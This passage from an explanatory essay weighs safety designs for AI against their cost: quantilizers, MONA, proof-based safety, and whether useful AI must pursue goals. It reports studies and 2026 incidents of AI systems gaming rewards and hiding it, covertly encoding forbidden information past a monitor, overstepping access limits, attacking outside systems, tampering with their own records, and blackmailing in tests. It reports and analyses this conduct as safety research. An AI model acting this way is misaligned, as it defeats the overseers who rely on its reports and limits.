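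This reply shows only that a collection of services doesn't have to act as an agent. A particular collection still might, and Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior as a subject for further study. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with him, calls his ideas important but expresses skepticism about many of his conclusions.

The checks work better the more the services differ. Suppose three checking services each miss 10% of harmful orders. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one harmful order in 1,000. But if half of each service's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss about one in 20. Companies now often fill every role with copies of one model, as Sumner did when some of Bun's agents translated code and others reviewed it. Those agents had narrow instructions, but the model behind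 them could have done any of the jobs.

### Picking at random from the better plans

A third approach limits how hard the system optimizes. The institute that Karnofsky criticized in 2012 later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the "quantilizer" there. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it works roughly like this:

1. Start from a trusted distribution of actions, *D*, such as the plans that human chemists would write, weighted by how likely they are to write them.
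2. Rank the plans by a score.
3. Keep the top fraction, *q*, and discard the rest.
4. Choose one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to its original probability.

With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the best-scoring 1% of plans. Each of these becomes 100 times as likely as before, and every other plan becomes impossible. If *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses action *a*, then

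*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm from each action, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*h*(*a*).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm and the sum on the right is the baseline's, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the baseline's. If one human plan in a million would be disastrous and *q* is 0.01, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous plan scores in the top 1%. If disastrous plans are spread evenly through the ranking, the chance stays at one in a million.

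The derivation doesn't use the score, so the limit holds even if the score is badly wrong. Suppose one in 10,000 of a chemist's plans would fill the order with glow-dimming compounds, and that these plans get the highest scores. An agent that maximizes the score will always choose one of them, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will do so at most 1% of the time.

A simpler design would subtract points for unusual plans and pick the plan with the best total. *When to use quantilization* explains why this gives no such guarantee. The agent still picks a single plan, and if that plan has a hidden flaw, the agent runs into it every time. Among methods that make no action more than 1/*q* times as likely, quantilizing gets the highest expected score.

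The guarantee is only as good as the baseline, though. It also becomes weak when useful plans are rare, because the quantilizer can multiply the chance of a useful plan by at most 1/*q* too:

| Useful plans in the baseline | Disastrous plans in the baseline | *q* | Useful plan chosen, at most | Disaster, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 100% | 1 in 10 |
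| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100% | 100%, which excludes nothing |

A quantilizer therefore helps most when people propose good plans fairly often and disastrous ones very rarely. To find a cure that no chemist would think of, the company would have to make *q* so small that the protection disappeared.

Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. An agent that makes 10,000 separate choices, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. A harmful scheme can also extend over several choices. If the agent quantilizes each of three steps with *q* = 0.01, a particular sequence can become 100³, or a million, times as likely as in the baseline. The company could instead have the agent choose one complete plan at the start, but then the agent could respond to the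 laboratory's results only in ways the plan already covered.

Developers also need a baseline, and in practice they would get it by training a model to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a related limit that was standard for leading language models, a penalty for moving too far from an imitative base model. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator is uncertain what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. An agent trained for reward can exploit this. If the imitator puts the chance of a disastrous plan at one in 1,000 when the true human rate is one in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could choose such a plan 10% of the time.

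More training data helps very slowly, because something new always comes up. Cohen and his co-authors also trained a language model under this kind of penalty and found that it exploited the base model's uncertainty. The results were bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, though nobody has a practical version to test.

The experimental evidence on quantilizers is mixed. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested them on three games with flawed scores. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to hop forward got points for leaning forward, and an ordinary agent learned to lean until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on the better-scoring human demonstrations did better than the ordinary agent in all three games, but plain imitation of all the demonstrations did somewhat better than quantilizing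 in two. Quantilizing clearly helped only the hopping robot, and only at *q* = 0.01.

Many AI systems already use a similar method called best-of-*N*, which generates *N* candidates and uses the one with the highest score. No candidate can become more than *N* times as likely as in a single try, so the expected harm is at most *N* times that of a single try. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a threshold beyond which stronger selection on an imperfect score stops improving the true result and can make it worse. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a related problem in models that control robots, where selection increasingly favored actions whose scores were too high as *N* grew. Both papers study softer selection, which spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates, as a quantilizer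 does.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Reinforcement learning normally rewards an action for its results, including those many steps later, so an agent can learn a long scheme that nobody understands. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper named for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes rewarding each step separately. The agent gets any immediate reward for the step, plus a reward based on how useful an overseer thinks the step will be in the future, but no reward for what actually happens later.

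Suppose the drug company's agent can schedule a follow-up test that exposes compounds that only dim the glow. If it skips the test, it will report ten apparent successes and earn 10 points at the end, compared with three real successes and 3 points if it runs the test. Ordinary training therefore favors skipping it. With MONA, a chemist looks at the schedule before any results arrive and gives 2 points for including the test and none for leaving it out. Training ignores the later points, so it favors running the test. The chemist only needs to know that follow-up tests are a good idea, not that the agent could have cheated.

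Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings where cheating takes more than one step.

The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. It got one reward for valid, correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it never saw.

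The same model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality covertly through the tone of its rewrite. For a Welsh applicant, it described a tiny gap between income and expenses as a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but for an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned of "very little disposable income". A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. With MONA, the model did about as well as a model can without using nationality.

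In a simple grid world, a program earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. With ordinary training, the program learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. This scored higher because an extra point makes up for as many as 100 extra moves. With MONA, the program pushed in one box, as the researchers intended.

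These results are encouraging, but the researchers designed all three settings to make multi-step cheating possible, and the two with language models lasted only two steps. In a fourth setting, two agents might have learned to rig a series of auctions, but they didn't settle into rigging them under either kind of training. That experiment therefore couldn't show whether MONA helps.

MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that looks up the expected answers. MONA also doesn't remove the incentive to impress the overseer, since approval is part of the reward. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people.

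The overseer must also avoid judging a step by its results. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on what a fixed copy of the model would decide next, the hidden signals came back. This restriction is awkward for a laboratory, where results are the best evidence of whether a plan was good. The chemist can learn from past experiments, but she must decide whether to approve a step before she sees its results.

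MONA's drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder until they saw how the game developed. MONA would probably never have taught AlphaGo that move. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning perfectly. But when the score is flawed, a baffling strategy might be brilliant or might exploit the flaw. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, since people could still catch and correct most cheating.

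### Acting only with a proof

All of these limits leave some chance of harm that is hard to measure. A more ambitious idea is to let a system act only if someone can prove that the action is safe. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Bengio and other researchers described this approach as "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

1. A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
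2. A **specification** states which effects are acceptable.
3. A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The proof may concern a probability, for example that the chance of a fire is below one in a million per year. Scientist AI's guardrail also uses a probability of harm, but a trained predictor estimates it without proof. Aguirre's idea of a guarantee is close to Dalrymple's. Aguirre wants a number for how likely a failure is and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other safety-critical equipment.

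In March 2025, Aguirre wrote that people could prove only simple properties of fairly short programs, and he expected AI to extend that range. AI has since made much longer proofs possible, such as the Lean versions of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. People could check proofs about software in the same way, without trusting the agents that wrote them. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the online version of one of Aguirre's chapters, calls for a large government effort to prove that AI systems have features such as a working off-switch.

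Progress on proofs helps much less with the other two parts. The company could probably prove that its robot's control program never opens two particular valves at the same time. But proving that a compound is safe to swallow would take a mathematical model of the human body that included every way a drug can hurt someone, and nobody has one. Farquhar and colleagues similarly argue that limiting agents to safe actions works where people know which actions are dangerous, but that in the real world there are usually many ways to bring about the same result.

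A gap in the world model can easily add far more risk than the proof calculates. Suppose the proven chance of a serious accident is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, in which case an accident is 10% likely. The real chance is then about one in 1,000, a thousand times the proven figure. A longer proof wouldn't help, because the error is in what the proof assumes.

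Designers can respond by requiring the proof to hold for a whole range of possible worlds, and by having the robot stop when its sensors detect something outside that range. This is reasonable for a robot in a sealed room. But for a system that negotiates with people or trades in markets, a range wide enough to be believable would probably leave very few actions that anyone could prove safe.

### What each limit gives up

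Limits hinder some kinds of work more than others. Aguirre's test hardly hinders the drug company at all, because a narrow agent can still run the laboratory. It hinders a project that combines chemistry, law and manufacturing much more, because a general expert system could advise people but not act for them. Aguirre thinks society would lose surprisingly little overall.

Drexler's services could in principle do all of this work, since people can always add another service. But people have to stay between the services to prevent the services from turning into an agent, and this takes time. If a project has 1,000 handoffs and a person spends five minutes on each, the handoffs take about 83 hours. A drug company could easily spare the time, but it would be a serious burden for a software project with 100,000 handoffs.

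A quantilizer gives up little when the user wants ordinary work done quickly. A system limited to what good engineers might do could have supplied much of what Sumner paid for in the Bun rewrite. But the job involved thousands of separate fixes, and the guarantee weakens with each new choice. MONA is better suited to long projects, and it allows more improvement on human work because people can often recognize a good step they wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval matches the value an expert could get by continuing from each step, a perfectly trained agent will earn at least as much reward as the expert.

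Requiring proofs reduces an AI's capability least where people can write down exactly what they want, as in mathematics and some software. In medicine or politics, the requirement would rule out nearly everything, including most of what doctors and officials do now.

Discoveries that trusted people would neither propose nor recognize are the hardest to keep. A quantilizer would almost never choose one, and MONA would give the agent no reason to learn one. The company could ask for a list of high-scoring plans that its agent had passed over and test a few in the laboratory. Some might be the chemical equivalent of Move 37, but others would just be new ways to dim the glow, and the chemists would have to tell them apart.

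## Does solving hard problems require pursuing goals?

AlphaGo learned Move 37 through training that rewarded it for winning, and MONA would probably never have taught it that move. If the best discoveries always depend on such training, goal-directedness is like the carbon dioxide from a cement kiln, which comes from the reaction that makes the product. If they don't, developers could in principle supply the capability without goal-directedness, just as electricity can be generated without the smoke from a coal plant.

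Whether solving hard problems requires pursuing goals depends on what the goals are about. A chess program selects moves for their effect on the game, so it has a goal, but it does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. A dangerous agent selects its outputs for their effects on the wider world, including its off switch and its developers. Solving a hard problem nearly always takes some kind of search, and a search needs a standard for what counts as a good solution. The dispute is whether a system that searches well enough will also develop goals about the world.

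### Choosing what to learn from

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents would be more intelligent than tools. The argument includes a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so it can do at least as well as the tool, and it can do better where acting helps.

The proof assumes, as Gwern notes, that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. It also doesn't show how big the advantage is. An agent that can do everything a non-agent can, and more, may still be no better at a particular problem.

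Most of the essay argues that the advantage is big, because a system learns faster if it can choose its own data. Suppose a chemist wants to find the lowest concentration at which a compound slows an enzyme, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If she tests concentrations at random, she needs roughly 1,000 tests. If she always tests the midpoint of the range that still contains the threshold, she needs only ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, reaching an error of *ε* takes on the order of 1/*ε* tests with random data and log(1/*ε*) with chosen data.

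This saves tests but not always time. Each midpoint depends on the previous result, so ten tests of 12 days each take 120 days. A laboratory with enough equipment could run all 1,000 random tests at once and finish in 12 days.

Gwern finds the same advantage at every level of a neural network. Networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to focus on, how long to compute and which examples to train on. Other programs can choose the network's design. At the outermost level, a system acts on its surroundings and learns from the results. AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions absent from those records.

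A fixed dataset can be useless for teaching a robot arm to grip an object. Gripping takes a long series of precise movements, so a collection of random movements would probably contain no successful grips. A robot that can experiment can start from its best attempt so far and improve on it. Gwern adds that fixed data can also make a tool unsafe. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their work contain few examples of them, and a tool trained on those records may do something foolish in an unusual situation.

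This is a strong argument for letting a system choose, but most of the choices don't involve goals about the world. The chemist's midpoint rule can be written in one line of code. A network that gives more weight to one part of a sentence has no goal outside its own calculation, and AlphaGo's reward depended only on the board. The argument for such goals is stronger when the useful experiments are open-ended. A system that has to find a laboratory, negotiate with a supplier and change its plans after a fire must make plans about the real world, which includes its own off switch.

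### Getting around obstacles

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not anyone wants that. They attribute this to training on long tasks, since longer tasks need more initiative. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found that the length of the tasks these systems can complete has been growing exponentially.

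To see why a task's length matters, suppose each step has a 2% chance of hitting an obstacle, such as a missing file. One system stops at any obstacle, while another gets around nine out of ten.

| Length of task | Finished by the system that stops | Finished by the system that gets around obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 90% | 99% |
| 100 steps | 13% | 82% |

Training does little to favor the second system on short tasks. On long tasks, that system earns about six times as much reward as the first, so training will strongly favor whatever makes a system keep going.

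Some obstacles are there on purpose, though. An agent that is good at getting around a missing file may also be good at getting around a refused permission, since both stand between it and its reward. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two models doing things nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI's o1 left its test environment to fix some broken tests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating.

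Their argument explains why training on long tasks produces persistence, but it doesn't establish that persistence in one task turns into a goal that lasts beyond it. A program might write a long novel, planting a clue in chapter 2 for use in chapter 30, without having any aims outside the book. Developers can also penalize an agent for ignoring a refused permission, so that the two kinds of obstacle no longer look alike in training. It is much less certain that the agent would apply that lesson to restrictions the developers never thought of.

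### Keeping the goals outside the model

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern that tools and agents are specialized for different work and needn't compete. He accepts that people will build useful agents and that humans won't always supervise each step. But he thinks the best way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a large model to predict static data. He compares such a model to a forklift, because it does the hard work for whatever system is built around it. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing used to train GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, went into prediction, with only a little more training to turn it into a chatbot.

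A training stage's share of computing is a poor measure of what it contributes, since a short stage could still supply something essential. The figure also describes a model built before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Barak's broader claim, that prediction supplies most of the ability, is easier to test, and researchers have tried to do so in several experiments.

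Drexler's services suggest another way to separate solving hard problems from pursuing goals. Most of the choices on Gwern's list, such as which examples to train on or how to design a network, arise during development. A development service could make those choices for a translation program, and the finished program would still only translate.

An appendix to the 2026 Scientist AI paper answers the objection that a competitive AI must run experiments, ask questions and use software tools, and that anything less active will lose to its rivals. It argues that the whole system can do all of this while the predictor inside it has no goals. People or auditable code would direct the activity, and the results would reach the predictor only as new information. Bengio and colleagues allow a tool call only if it makes the answer to the current question more accurate. If a trained component picks the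 calls, its developers must define success as better prediction, never as an effect in the world.

This accepts much of what Gwern says about the value of choosing data, but moves the choosing somewhere people can inspect it. However, Gwern mentions in connection with oracles that a system can make the world more predictable by simplifying it. Suppose a component has to help forecast how many patients will visit a clinic tomorrow, and it has access to the clinic's booking system. It could look up the appointments, or it could cancel them all and forecast zero with near certainty. A component that can only read databases can't cancel appointments. But one that runs real experiments has to be able to change things, so its developers must find a way to reward it for learning about the world without also rewarding it for making the world simpler.

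According to the appendix, developers would lose the protection if they trained the predictor itself on the results of its own actions. So the appendix's case for separation holds only if prediction from a fixed dataset is good enough, with search and experiments added from outside.

### What reinforcement learning adds

If a model already gets its abilities from learning to predict, and reinforcement learning only brings them out, goal-seeking training looks easier to replace. Researchers test this by letting a model try each problem many times. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. If training raises the success rate on single tries but not the 256-try rate, it has probably made an existing ability more reliable. If the 256-try rate rises too, the model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before.

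A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues found mostly the first pattern. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why that might happen. In a common training method, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training signal for attempt *i* is essentially

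*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*)/*σ*,

where *rᵢ* is its score, *r̄* is the group's average and *σ* is the standard deviation. If two out of eight attempts succeed, each correct one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and every signal is zero. The model learns nothing from the problems that are too hard for it.

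Cai and colleagues tried adding a teacher. They used 256 attempts per problem to find the edge of a model's ability, then trained the model on worked solutions to 20 problems near that edge, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times with each of five models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and tested the models on two AIME mathematics competitions and a set of 500 other problems. Averaged over all the models and tests, the results were:

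| | Before | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After the version with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 8.0% | 12.8% | 17.5% |
| Solved at least once in 256 | 49.0% | 48.5% | 58.8% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved in one try by more than half but barely changed the share solved within 256 tries. With the teacher, the models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the original models had never solved, but failed on 38 that the original models had solved.

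The averages combine very different results. Ordinary training raised Qwen3-8B's 256-try rate from 42% to 57% but lowered a Llama model's from 49% to 34%. Evidently, it can sometimes expand the range of problems a small model can solve. Luck may inflate the 256-try scores, though. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Cai and colleagues mention other researchers who found clearer gains from reinforcement learning when they judged the reasoning as well as the answer, or trained for longer. But *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites more recent evidence that such training mainly activates abilities the model already had.

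For small models doing mathematics, then, Barak seems to be mostly right. The models learned even their new abilities by imitating worked solutions. But somebody has to write those solutions, and a problem that nobody has solved has none to imitate. Trial and error may then be the only way forward, as it was for AlphaGo once it had learned what human players knew.

Reliability is also more important than the 256-try test suggests. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will almost never finish a task of 100 steps, but at 99.9% it will finish nine times out of ten. This may be why reinforcement learning matters so much for agents even if it teaches them few new ideas. Making an existing behavior more common can also be dangerous, even when the model gains no new ability. For example, training might raise a model's rate of cheating from one attempt in 1,000 to one in two.

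### Better answers or goals about the world?

Training on checkable problems can take two forms. In one, the model gets a mathematics problem, writes an answer and receives a score. Nothing it does to the outside world can change the score, so training doesn't reward it for trying to influence the world. In the other, the model works for hours with files, test programs and sometimes people, and its score depends on the state it leaves them in, so training rewards it for influencing its surroundings.

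The first kind can still go wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a model that can't yet solve the problems but gets partial credit for putting a number in a box. It quickly learns to produce neat, confident, boxed answers that are wrong, though the fault is confined to the answers.

Reading a model's written reasoning might help tell the difference, but a sensible-looking chain of reasoning is weak evidence about how the model reached its conclusion. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at successive points and checking how much the answer changed. Rewarding correct answers was not enough to make the answer depend on the reasoning.

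When the score depends on someone's reaction, training can favor manipulation directly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) studied models rewarded only for how far they shifted a listener's beliefs. The training made several dishonest strategies more common. Using cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, the study also measured how strongly each of 42 strategies correlated with the shift in belief of a stubborn listener, played by another language model. Misrepresentation and false information had some of the strongest correlations, but several honest strategies also correlated with a shift. These correlations don't prove that the strategies caused the shift.

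Bad habits learned on one kind of task may also spread to others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat on them, then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. If this happens generally, a flaw in a coding test could produce something much closer to a goal about the world.

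The best experimental evidence for separation comes from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026). The researchers improved a model's scores by having software repeatedly rewrite its instructions, without changing the model itself. When the scoring could be cheated, the rewritten instructions described the cheating in plain language. After the researchers deleted those passages, the model behaved better and kept its legitimate gains. At least in these tests, the cheating could be separated from the useful skill, and this was easy because both were written in English. In ordinary reinforcement learning, they are mixed together in billions of numbers, and nobody can simply delete the bad ones.

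### What agents did in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 showed how agents behave when a task and a restriction conflict. The largest took place in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were accidentally impossible.

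The agents seem to have attacked the company mainly to learn how the test would score them. METR found that they joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group, and some tampered with records of what they had done, though only on a small scale. METR had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, so the details may change.

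In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The models had been told during testing that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer evidence, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task.

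Milder cases came up in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude reaching restricted data and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. In most of these cases, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the restriction when it should have stopped. Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI also took unauthorized actions online in a British safety evaluation, Stokel-Walker reported in August in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

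This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies, because the agents kept going when an obstacle should have stopped them. The evidence that they had lasting goals is much weaker. The Claude models were trying to finish the exercise they had been given, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score. But the Hugging Face attack, in which several hundred agents had the same short-term goal, shows that agents don't need lasting goals to do serious harm.

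### Competing explanations

Bengio thinks the incidents follow from how developers train these models. His September 2026 essay builds on his earlier account of imitation and approval. He adds that developers now also reward models for reasoning their way to checkable answers and for completing tasks with software and people. In his view, a model keeps behaving after training as though the rewards were still coming. He also thinks agents whose goals overlap have a reason to communicate and cooperate, which would account for the 1,200 agents that shared what they learned.

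He uses "goals" as a way to predict behavior and doesn't claim that the models have feelings or intentions like ours. If he is right, larger models trained for longer will search more effectively for ways to get what training rewarded, so misbehavior could grow more severe until developers change the training. However, his essay came after the incidents it explains, and he presents his explanations as hypotheses.

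A simpler explanation is that people specified the tasks badly. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and none of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems were off limits. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the cases it reported in October, but adds that users give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Poor specification also can't fully explain the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents recognized that it was out of scope.

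Another possibility is that the training has particular flaws that developers can fix. Anthropic looked for the source of Claude's tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and found no single cause. The tendency appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, which counts against the idea that the rewards were producing it. More training on good conduct reduced it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

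Those figures can support either side. The fall from 80% to 30% suggests that the behavior isn't tied to capability, but 30% is still very high. The newer models did this only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so nobody knows what they would do on a real network. Anthropic's pre-release checks hadn't revealed that misbehavior this severe was possible.

Training text may also be partly responsible. Anthropic traced Claude's earlier use of blackmail in fictional tests to internet writing that portrays AI as evil and intent on survival. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company considers the behavior fully removed from newer models. Removing one behavior may leave related ones in place, however, as later case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describe models acting against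 a user's instructions in other ways, such as to protect another model.

All of these explanations could be partly true. A model might learn from human writing how people get around rules, become more persistent through reinforcement learning, and then receive an impossible task. The incidents show that current training often produces too much persistence. But the models involved were all trained in broadly similar ways, so the incidents can't establish that every method of reaching the same capability would have this effect.

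### Evidence that would favor each side

Investigators could learn more from each incident than they usually do. METR has called for independent studies of root causes. According to The Decoder, METR's questions include whether investigators can trace the misbehavior to particular reinforcement learning runs, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with the cause. The answers would help show whether the misbehavior came from a fault in a few training tasks or is a general result of rewarding success.

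| Test | Result that would suggest goals are part of the capability | Result that would suggest they are removable |
|---|---|---|
| Give successive models impossible tasks with clearly stated limits | More capable models break the limits more often, or improvements disappear on unfamiliar tasks | Violations fall toward zero, including on tasks unlike those in training |
| Remove faulty tasks from training and repeat it | Agents still learn to get around restrictions as tasks grow longer | The misbehavior disappears and the agents stay equally capable |
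| Give a large predictor many attempts at problems that trained agents can solve | It fails however often it tries | It finds the solutions, and simple code can pick them out |
| Compare a predictor and an agent on new scientific questions, with equal computing power | The predictor falls far behind | The predictor keeps up, with people or auditable code choosing the experiments |

The last comparison would be the most informative, because it would test the substitute itself. LawZero's first products won't answer the question if they are guardrails for existing agents. The predictor would have to work on problems that nobody has solved, so that neither system could draw on existing solutions. The researchers would also have to agree beforehand on how to measure goal-directedness. Otherwise, if the predictor succeeded, one side could say that it had been an agent all along.

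## How much would be lost by doing without agents?

A system without goals about the world might do worse than an agent on new scientific problems but still be the better choice if the difference were small enough. Economists can estimate the difference by studying how easily tools could do agents' work, or by simulating whole economies with and without agents.

### A number for how easily tools replace agents

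A simple formula shows how the elasticity of substitution works for tools and agents. Suppose a company uses tools, *T*, and agents, *A*, to produce an output

*Y* = (0.5·*T*ʳ + 0.5·*A*ʳ)^(1/*r*).

The elasticity is 1/(1 − *r*). It also describes how the company reacts to prices. At an elasticity of 2, if agents become twice as expensive relative to tools, the company will use four times as many tools per agent as before.

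When *T* = *A* = 1, output is also 1. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5, and removing the agents cuts output to 0.5², or a quarter. The company can restore it by using four times as many tools, since 0.5·√*T* = 1 when *T* = 4, though that may be expensive.

At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(0.5/*T* + 0.5/*A*). As the number of agents approaches zero, 0.5/*A* grows without limit and output falls to zero, however many tools the company has. Even if the company loses only half of its agents, adding tools can bring output closer and closer to its old level but never fully restore it.

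| Elasticity | Output without agents | Tools needed to restore output |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 35% | 2.8 times as many |
| 2 | 25% | 4 times as many |
| 1.25 | 3% | 32 times as many |
| 1 or less | 0% | No quantity is enough |

Output falls most when the last agents are removed. At an elasticity of 2, removing the first tenth of agents reduces output by 5%, but removing the last tenth reduces it from 43% to 25% of its original level. A cautious policy might still have to remove them all, since one misaligned agent could cause a disaster.

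Nobody has published an estimate of this elasticity for tools and agents. It is probably high for forecasting, where a tool already does the job, and low for projects like the Bun rewrite, where people were paying to avoid doing the work themselves.

### What substitution does to growth

Energy economists have studied the same number for longer. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes everything from a clean input and a dirty one. Scientists choose which of the two to improve. When the inputs are substitutes, scientists prefer the one that is already ahead, because it has the larger market and each improvement builds on better machines. The dirty input starts ahead, so without policy it stays ahead, and the economy uses more and more of it until the environment collapses.

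The remedy depends on the elasticity:

- **Well above 1:** A temporary subsidy for clean research is enough, if the environment is in good enough condition at the start. Once clean machines have caught up, scientists go on improving them without the subsidy, and the economy stops using more of the dirty input.
- **Slightly above 1:** The government has to intervene permanently. Better clean machines make the whole economy richer, and a richer economy also buys more of the dirty input.
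- **Below 1:** The economy can't grow without using more of the dirty input, so the only way to prevent a disaster is to stop growing.

The threshold between the first two cases is 1/(1 − *α*), where *α* measures how much production relies on machines. If *α* is one-third, the threshold is 1.5.

Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017), in *Substitution Between Clean and Dirty Energy Inputs*, estimated the elasticity for energy from data on 26 countries between 1995 and 2009. They found about 2 for electricity generation and close to 3 for industries outside the energy sector. Both figures are above 1.5, which is favorable, but they cover energy inputs rather than whole clean and dirty sectors. An earlier calculation they cite put electricity at only about 0.51. So even in energy, where the data are far better than for AI, published figures fall on both sides of the threshold between growth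 and no growth.

The elasticity may also change during a transition. *How constant is constant elasticity of substitution?* challenges the usual assumption that it is fixed, using a model in which the elasticity and the clean share of energy affect each other. So an estimate from the early years of solar power may be a poor guide to replacing the last coal plants, and an estimate from the easiest uses of AI tools might be a poor guide to the harder ones.

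Acemoglu and colleagues also found that delay is expensive. While the government waits, scientists keep improving the dirty technology, so the clean technology has more catching up to do and the period of slow growth lasts longer. Dugoua and Moscona (2025), in *The Economics of Climate Innovation*, cite a later estimate for the United States, in which waiting 50 years costs the equivalent of a permanent 1.7% cut in consumption.

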